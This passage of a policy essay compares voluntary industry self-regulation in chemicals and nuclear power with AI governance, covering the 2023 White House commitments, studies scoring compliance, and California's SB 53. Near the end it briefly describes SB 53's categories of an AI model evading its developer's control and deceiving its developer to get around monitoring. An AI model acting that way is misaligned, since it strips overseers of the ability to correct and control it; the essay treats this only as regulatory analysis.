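Before 1990, members and non-members cut their total emissions at similar rates. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by 10.8 percentage points for non-members but only 1.7 points for members. Measured plant by plant, the gap was narrower, with increases of 13.1 points for non-members and 5.7 for members.

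King and Lenox warn against concluding that the programme made its members worse. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the difference in relative scores was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison relied on limited data, because it depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The gap in total emissions persisted in the same kind of comparison, for which data from before the programme were also available.

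There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The programme may have helped with things that emissions data don't capture, such as accidents. It may also have helped non-members, if it led activists and neighbours to ask why those companies hadn't joined. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But there is no sign that joining made a company cut pollution faster than it would have otherwise, which is what the programme was supposed to do.

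Membership could also protect a company that did nothing. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen", because it made companies look alike to outsiders who could not see how each one behaved. After an accident, a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Wildeford argues that a common safety practice can make it harder for an AI company that skips it to defend itself in court. Membership in a common programme can make that defence easier, even for a company that has done nothing beyond joining.

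These findings depended on mandatory emissions reports. King and Lenox say a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries. A similar study of chatbot filters would need every company to measure its error rates in the same way and disclose the results.

By 2002, the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. If so, criticism can improve voluntary rules, but in this case improvement took more than a decade and a legal duty to disclose.

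### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear plant operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the classic account of how safety standards and management changed after the accident, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The operators are the hostages of the title because an accident at one plant can ruin all the others.

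INPO is much more intrusive than Responsible Care was. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know where to look for problems. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, thinks it also works because plants get numerical grades, and because chief executives attend the inspection debriefs and face pressure from their peers if their plants do badly. The grades are confidential, but they can affect what a plant pays for insurance.

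The nuclear industry also has a regulator that can close a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, call it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then send its own inspectors, and one of these referrals ended in a shutdown order. Referrals were rare, but operators knew that ignoring INPO's advice could lead to one, and possibly to a shutdown.

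| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed a member | The member itself | Inspectors, including staff from other plants |
| What the assessment produced | A yearly self-report signed by the chief executive | A confidential numerical grade |
| What a poor performer faced | Offers of help, and expulsion in theory | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC |
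| What the public could see | Plant emissions, because of a federal reporting law | Not the grades |

The public could see more of the chemical companies' performance than of the nuclear plants' grades, yet the nuclear scheme has the better reputation. So a guardrail may not need to be public if a competent inspector can see what is happening and report it to someone with the power to act.

Confidentiality also makes INPO's success harder to verify. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but INPO inspected every American plant while the NRC supervised them all, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement each produced.

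Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, gives INPO nearly all the credit. He points out that no law or executive order created it. Under the Price-Anderson system of accident liability, each operator shares the cost of an accident at any other operator's plant, so operators have a strong financial reason to inspect each other. A plant would also find it nearly impossible to get insurance without INPO membership. This is a good explanation of why INPO has more influence than a typical trade association, but it is a weak argument for doing without law, because Congress created the shared liability that motivates operators when it passed the Price-Anderson Act.

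Lochbaum (2008), an industry critic writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was less impressed with INPO's enforcement. INPO's standards are considerably higher than the NRC's, so a plant that breaks the NRC's rules must already have fallen below INPO's standards. He argued that effective enforcement by INPO would correct the decline before then. He cited the near miss at the Davis-Besse plant and outages of more than a year there and at the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan. These cases show that INPO can fail but not how often, because a plant that quietly fixed its problems after a bad grade would not make the news.

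In 2017 the NRC was looking for ways to make its engineering inspections more efficient, and proposed changes that would cover the same ground with 8 to 15% fewer staff hours. The nuclear industry proposed that companies assess themselves instead and send in the results, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). This would have removed some of the outside checking that distinguished the nuclear scheme from Responsible Care. INPO and the NRC still work alongside each other, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

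Frontier AI is like nuclear power in that a handful of companies matter most and a disaster at one could hurt them all. But Rees noted that government regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. One operator could therefore help another without losing customers to it. AI developers compete hard, and if one shares what it learns about making models safer, it may also help a rival sell its own.

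### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Chemicals and nuclear power are only two cases, and they differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, compared a larger set of companies that had made similar promises. Under an EPA policy, the agency can reduce or waive some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves in future. Short and Toffel followed hundreds of industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept that promise.

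Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had a poor compliance record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Short wrote in *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that voluntary regulation needs some "motivation to just do the right thing", and that an open threat turns it into a game of cat and mouse.

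The result about threats calls for caution, because companies that attract them may have been less willing to change in the first place. Every facility in the study was also subject to the Clean Air Act, so the facilities were promising to look for breaches of rules that regulators could already enforce. AI companies that promise to test their models for dangerous abilities often face no such rules. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

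Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. Both effects appeared only among facilities with clean records, so regulators seem to have relaxed mainly where companies were likely to keep their word without close monitoring, and could send their inspectors elsewhere.

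This is a problem for the argument that voluntary guardrails can bridge the time until standards exist. If AI companies resemble these facilities, guardrails will work best at the companies that would have been fairly careful anyway. Customers can't easily identify those companies, and new AI companies don't have the ten-year compliance record that an EPA inspector could look up.

### What it takes for a safeguard to pay

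A simple calculation helps to explain why inspection matters so much. Suppose that a safeguard costs a company C. If the company promises the safeguard and then skips it, there is a probability p that outsiders find out. The company then pays a legal sanction S and suffers other losses R, such as cancelled contracts. A company that cares only about money will bear the cost of the safeguard if:

C < p × (S + R)

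Take a safeguard that costs $50 million, a 20% chance of detection, and other losses of $100 million:

- With no legal sanction, breaking the promise has an expected cost of 0.2 × $100m = $20m. Skipping the safeguard saves $50m, so the company skips it.
- With a $1m fine, the most that California's frontier AI law allows for a violation, the expected cost is 0.2 × $101m = $20.2m. The fine hardly changes anything.
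- To match the cost of the safeguard, the sanction has to satisfy 0.2 × (S + $100m) = $50m, which gives S = $150m.

If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the expected cost is 0.5 × $100m = $50m, so the company breaks even on the safeguard without any fine. The table shows the values in between.

| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a breach with no fine | Fine needed to match the $50m safeguard |
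|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10m | $400m |
| 20% | $20m | $150m |
| 30% | $30m | about $67m |
| 40% | $40m | $25m |
| 50% | $50m | none |

Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 30% adds $10m to the expected cost of a breach. With the chance still at 20%, a fine would have to be $50m to add the same amount. Inspectors can therefore be very valuable even if the law allows only small penalties, as long as detection costs the company $100m in other ways.

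That assumption may be too generous. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra mentions evidence that consumers respond to price and don't care much about corporate responsibility. Companies in the same industry also partly share a reputation. Suppose a breach costs ten similar companies $100m each because the public can't tell them apart. The industry loses $1 billion, but the company that skipped the safeguard counts only its own $100m. Price-Anderson's shared liability doesn't make the company at fault pay for everyone's losses either, but it gives the other companies a reason to inspect it.

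Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, could not impose legal penalties, and its members assessed themselves, so violations were unlikely to be detected. In the nuclear industry, INPO sent inspectors, which made violations more likely to be detected, and the NRC could impose legal penalties.

The calculation counts harm to outsiders only if somebody makes the company pay for it, so a $50m safeguard that would spare strangers $1 billion of harm can still fail the test. It also ignores the safeguard's benefits to the company, such as preventing an expensive accident, and the cost of delaying a launch for a safety test, which may be much higher than the cost of the test if a rival launches first. Very large sanctions may also deter less than they should, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

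The calculation also treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a bigger fine gives companies more reason to hide a breach, which may lower that chance. It leaves out managers who keep a promise because they think they should. Short and Toffel's results suggest that such managers exist and that threats can discourage them, so a higher S may do less good than the formula implies.

### Whether voluntary rules crowd out law

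The formula also omits politics. A company may adopt a safeguard hoping to avoid a stricter law, and the safeguard can then be worth having even if it loses money by the formula.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this strategy could work. Their experiments examined how voters, activists and government officials, who can all press for environmental regulation, responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped the researchers reach activists. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

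Activists and officials reacted in this way as well as voters, even though one might expect people who work on environmental policy to notice when a voluntary programme requires much less than the law would. According to the Stanford GSB article, companies can signal to these groups that they are already solving the problem and that strict rules aren't worth the trouble.

Voluntary AI governance schemes are often criticised for binding only the companies that sign. Getting every company to sign would solve that problem, but according to Malhotra and colleagues' results, industry-wide schemes also weaken support for law the most. Full participation may still be worth that loss of support if the scheme is strict and someone checks compliance, but the programmes in the experiments were modest.

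Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of companies, activists who can boycott them, and a regulator. When there is no regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists. When there is one, they do so to pre-empt public rules. The journal version finds that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

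Suppose, in the earlier example, that a strict law would also cost the company $200m, and that a visible safeguard would make that law 15 percentage points less likely. This political benefit is worth 0.15 × $200m = $30m to the company. Added to the $20m expected cost of a breach, it comes to $50m, which equals the price of the safeguard. A credible threat of law can therefore motivate a company as much as a large fine would, before any law exists. This is the best case for voluntary guardrails, and it depends on lawmakers continuing to look serious.

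But the company wants the political benefit as cheaply as possible. If a $10m programme looks just as good to legislators, the company can spend $10m, gain the same $30m, and leave out the $50m safeguard. This works only if nobody can tell the two programmes apart. Independent inspection would therefore help legislators as well as customers, because it would show legislators which promises are a reason to delay legislation.

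*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that society could benefit in some conditions when self-regulation crowds out public regulation, because self-regulation can cost less. But it adds that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort. A voluntary programme that achieved most of what a law would have, at half the cost, would be a reasonable substitute, but Responsible Care in the 1990s is unlikely to have met that standard.

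The experiments are stronger evidence that guardrails delay law than a list of corporate AI principles is, because the researchers controlled what each participant saw. But a bill can still fail because of lobbying, gridlock or an election, even if public support for it holds up. The experiments were also about environmental problems, which people have known about for decades. People know less about AI and might be easier to reassure, or they might trust AI companies less to begin with.

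### Private standards as the best attainable option

Holding voluntary schemes to this standard may seem unfair, since governments fail too. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes this point central to its case for governing AI through private standards. The paper grants that an ideal regulator would be expert, fast, democratically accountable and cheap to run, but no real institution is all of these at once. Democratic procedures take time, and the people who know most about a technology often have a financial interest in it. The paper invokes what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. It describes private standards as a "second-best" solution that works better in practice than traditional regulation.

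Mueller and Yoo have in mind standards more specific than a list of ethical principles. Companies, academics and often civil society groups negotiate these standards in joint organisations, and companies then choose whether to adopt them. Mueller and Yoo think this process draws on people who understand the technology, lets competing standards coexist, adapts quickly, and works across borders. They cite the internet, mobile networks, cybersecurity and encryption as precedents. Private bodies wrote the specifications for USB-C connectors and for the language of web pages, and both spread around the world.

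These are real successes, but most of them had an advantage that safety standards lack. A phone maker that ignores the USB-C specification makes a phone that doesn't fit its customers' chargers. Customers notice at once, and the maker loses the sale. In the formula's terms, p is close to 1 and R is large, so no fine is needed. But a company that skips a safety test can ship a product that works well for its buyers, and the harm may come months later to somebody who never bought it. The chemical industry had this second problem.

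Cybersecurity is a closer precedent for AI because weak security is often invisible until an attack. It also gives less support to a purely voluntary approach, since even federal agencies did not have to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework until an executive order required it.

Mueller and Yoo could reasonably reply that Responsible Care was not the kind of scheme they want. A trade association wrote it, and chemical company executives sat on the association's board. A standard negotiated with outsiders might have set actual targets for emissions. They could also point out that members and non-members were subject to the same federal law, so King and Lenox tested whether a voluntary programme added anything to that law, but not whether a strict new statute would have worked better.

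Both replies are fair, but King and Lenox emphasise that nobody checked the members or punished them, and better drafting would not have solved that problem. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards are nonbinding and vulnerable to capture by industry, and they expect careful institutional design and government support to make these weaknesses manageable. That design might need the sanctions that King and Lenox propose, imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people outside the industry who can investigate a company's performance. A state regulator or an independent certifier could do this. Journalists and campaign groups could at least publish what they find, if they can get the data.

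The nuclear case supports part of Mueller and Yoo's argument. Plant operators wrote stricter standards than the government's and supplied inspectors with first-hand experience of running a reactor, whom a regulator may struggle to recruit. But the NRC backed those inspectors. Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with traditional government regulation and, for reasons of space, set aside the many possible combinations of the two, of which INPO is one.

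## The 2023 White House commitments: how sixteen companies kept their promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, officials and executives negotiated the terms without public deliberation or authorisation from Congress. Researchers have checked the commitments one by one.

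The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the companies promised:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using both staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, against hackers and disloyal employees.
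4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, or add AI to existing reward schemes.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails, and what it should and shouldn't do.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about the technology.

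Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else on the market in July 2023. For the September signatories, the White House lowered the threshold to each company's own best model. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that they didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

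### What happened to the promised regulation

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September it described them as "an important bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, also wanted binding rules to follow (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). The bridge argument was thus official policy, and it had a stated end point, which Selz's version lacks.

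The government at first followed the commitments with action. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that the White House said built on them. By July 2024 federal agencies had completed every task the order made due within 270 days, including draft guidelines for developers on preventing misuse of their models. Much of this work was guidance that companies could ignore, but it was more specific than the original promises.

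The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and Congress has not passed a general law covering the same issues. Nobody cancelled the commitments, so by their own terms they still apply. It isn't clear what would end them. California has since enacted some similar duties, but the 2023 text doesn't specify whether state rules count.

This history doesn't show that the commitments delayed regulation. The administration drew on them for an executive order, and a new president revoked that order because he disagreed with it. But the companies' promises had no deadline, and the only binding step that followed was an order that a president could revoke alone. The White House said it would pursue legislation, much as the Obama administration had with its privacy code, but the commitments came without the kind of transition plan that Liu recommends.

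### How a vague sentence becomes a score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to establish whether the companies had kept their commitments. The commitments set no thresholds for compliance, so the researchers first had to decide what each one required. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on all of them, for a total of 480 judgements.

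A company got a point for each action that its own public documents showed it had taken. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, and counted only what they had gathered by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every pair separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%.

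The seventh commitment shows how this worked. Its main sentence commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned each of these into an indicator and wrote a test for it:

| Promise | What a company had to show | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with enough resources and authority to deal with risks | 2 of 16 |
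| Advance AI safety research | Research, or tools for building safeguards and testing safety | 12 of 16 |
| Advance privacy | Efforts to reduce privacy risks from users' prompts or stored data | 10 of 16 |
| Protect children | Work against child sexual abuse material, for instance with a specialist charity | 11 of 16 |

These tests are reasonable, but others could have written different ones. OpenAI failed the first because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Adobe failed the second because its research was about fairness, which Wang and colleagues did not count as safety research. Adobe could fairly object, since the title of the seventh commitment mentions research on bias and discrimination. Meta passed the fourth through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that the encryption on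 its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers gave a company credit for constructive steps even when its other conduct contradicted them. They also questioned whether such vague commitments mean much.

### What the companies could show

The average score was 53.3%, or 256 points out of 480. (The abstract of the published conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%.) No company could show that it had kept every promise. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

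| Commitment | Average score | A part that companies found easy or hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 35% | 2 of 16 covered all the listed risks |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 of 16 had a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with government |
| Securing model weights | 23% | 1 developer described a programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | 4 of 16 had set up a dedicated scheme for AI |
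| Labelling AI content | 92% | 14 of 16 got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | 5 of 16 reported tests for severe risks |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 2 of 16 empowered a trust and safety team |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | None had a sustained programme to help citizens understand AI |

In their public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only five published the results of safety tests for severe dangers such as chemical or biological weapons. The commitments were supposed to add things that customers don't pay for, but most companies had the least to show in those areas.

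Labelling scored unusually high, at 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label and got full marks. The eight that did make them still averaged about 84%. Many of those eight follow a shared industry standard for recording where content came from, and six sit on the committee that steers it.

The figure for model weights needs a similar correction, in the other direction. Wang and colleagues report a headline average of 17%, with eleven companies on zero. They scored 16 companies on three indicators, for a possible total of 48 points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each, which makes eight points, or 17%. But the detailed results also give Palantir all three points by default, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models. Including those points raises the average to 23%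 and leaves ten companies on zero. Excluding Palantir gives eight points out of 45, or 18%. On any of these counts, most of the companies had published nothing to show that they guarded their models as promised.

The default points don't change the overall picture much. Without the 32 for labelling and Palantir's three for model weights, the companies earned 221 of the remaining 445 points, just under 50%. Critics could also reasonably object that seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only three cover model weights, although a stolen model could do far more harm than a thin report. Counting each of the eight commitments equally gives an average of 49%.

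Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Joining the forum could itself earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that explains less than seven of the roughly 34 percentage points between the two groups. The July 2023 signatories also did better, averaging 69% against 45% for the September signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the July group's businesses better.

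### What the scores leave out

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish evidence. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises in which staff tried to make its systems misbehave, but got no point for internal testing because it didn't show that the exercises covered the required risks. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, since details of how they guard their model weights could help an attacker. But every indicator for model weight security had at least one developer that met it publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

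A high score can also mislead, because a company may publish a good policy and ignore it. Wang and colleagues had no way to check what companies did internally, so their scores measure how much evidence the companies had disclosed. This is related to how the companies behaved but can differ from it a lot.

It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. A company that was already paying outsiders to find bugs long before 2023 would get the same point as one that started because of its promise. To distinguish the two, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or scores for similar companies that never signed. Mandatory emissions reports gave King and Lenox both kinds of comparison for chemical makers, but no law required similar reports from AI companies.

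Wang and colleagues also mention a check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who asked the original seven companies what they had done in the year after the first signing. Six replied. She found that they had taken steps on testing and watermarking, but she found less evidence of progress on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report problems. Her findings broadly agree with the scores, but they rely on the companies' own accounts and, like the scores, can't show whether the commitments caused the companies' actions.

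The companies kept their promises unevenly, at least in public, and it is unclear whether the promises made AI safer. Companies faced no penalty for falling short. Apple signed, showed evidence for four of 30 indicators, and did not have to explain the shortfall.

### Three proposed repairs

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A promise to "protect children" is too vague, but a promise to have outside experts test every major model for named dangers, and to publish a summary, would come much closer.

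They also want each commitment tailored to a particular company, or to a particular role such as developing models or running the platforms that distribute model output. It makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't build models to improve its security around model weights.

Finally, the public should be able to verify compliance. Companies could publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and, ideally, what they changed because of it. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its promises. Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model, although it reflects the company's own judgement of its compliance.

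In 2024, a second set of White House commitments, on sexual images made or shared without consent, followed some of this advice by giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations. Other schemes repeated the old mistakes, including the 2024 AI Elections Accord, in which technology companies promised to fight deceptive AI content about elections. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the accord required no reporting and had no agreed measures of progress, and that independent observers often couldn't verify what the companies said they had done.

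The three recommendations would make broken promises easier to detect, but they would not add an enforcer or a penalty. They would therefore help only to the extent that customers or investors punish companies that break their promises.

### Later scorings, from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full scoring of the 2023 commitments, so the evidence on them stops at the end of 2024. Later assessments mostly cover newer promises, and their results are no better. For instance, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published them.

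The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top four companies finished in nearly the same order in Wang and colleagues' study, where OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic. The two sets of scores aren't otherwise comparable, because the index covers far more than kept promises, and its indicators for voluntary commitments don't include the 2023 White House commitments.

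The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One argument for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But with the condition, the pledge no longer binds a company when competition makes it most tempting to continue.

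These pledges were separate from the 2023 commitments, but they show a weakness in any scoring of voluntary promises. A company that rewrites a promise before breaking it can truthfully report full compliance with the new version. Scorers can catch some of this by grading the wording of the promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this on a scale from 0 to 100% and scores "we may consider" lower than "we will".

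Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its graders share its worries. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. These are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the difference between a C and a D+. They matter less for the weakened pledges, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

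The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, is more critical in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It finds that in recent months companies have tended to set aside commitments that conflicted with releasing a model. Its examples include OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The group argues that the model's high rating for hacking ability should have triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's own framework.

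Outsiders may also be finding it harder to check companies' promises. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which follows 13 organisations, finds uneven progress in public reporting and warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. Private disclosure can still work if it is backed by a regulator with real power, as INPO's confidential grades are. If an AI company reports only to officials without such power, the public loses the ability to check its promises without anyone else gaining the power to enforce them.

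## California's SB 53: company safety frameworks turned into a legal duty

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments faced no penalty for breaking them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which is a plan for testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. The state can sue for penalties if developers don't follow their own plans.

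### From company policy to state law

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of conditional promises. For example, if a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger security and safeguards before going further. OpenAI published a similar draft Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

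Also in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that point. These promises were much more specific than the White House commitments, and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates made them too. But nobody could enforce them, and the companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

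Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wanted binding rules. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, developers would have had to test these models for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly, and undergo an outside audit every year. The bill would also have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Some critics, whose case the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises, said that a threshold based on computing power would go out of date. It could end up covering routine models while missing smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Both chambers passed it anyway,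 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His objections, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), were that it was too broad and not properly based on risk. (CCIA is a trade association for technology companies.)

Newsom had also asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The following month Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow that advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. By then, lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal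 Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

SB 53 is good evidence that a guardrail can become law. In the statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature found that major developers had already "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. So it required every large developer to do what leading companies already did, a little over two years after Anthropic's first policy.

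The voluntary frameworks may also have limited what the law required. SB 1047 would have required a written safety plan too, so the veto mainly deprived California of the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability. SB 53 kept the written plan, which companies were already used to. According to the Carnegie Endowment, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. There is no good evidence that the frameworks caused the veto, and lobbying is a simpler explanation. But the frameworks gave legislators who needed a bill that could pass a template that companies had written themselves. Pho reports that Wiener now regards the choice of the narrower law as a mistake.

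### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is to multiply the model's parameters (its learned numbers) by the tokens (fragments of text) it learns from, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

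6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

That is below the threshold, but if the developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 calculations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

This threshold has the same problem that critics found in SB 1047, since a developer may find a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

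A covered developer has to publish some basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents to the state. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. They have to publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights, and the risks of models used only internally. With each new model, they also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

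One of the ten topics is how the company incorporates national and international standards. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to align their frameworks with NIST's generative AI profile or ISO/IEC 42001.

The frameworks only have to deal with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

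- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The definition would exclude an incident that injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property, as well as nearly all failures of customer-service chatbots.

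SB 53's duty to report incidents mostly covers events that have already caused harm. Developers have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. If a foreign spy stole a developer's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would not normally have to report it under SB 53. The main exception to the requirement of actual harm is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that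 state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer has to keep.

Employees may know about problems that never reach the state. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

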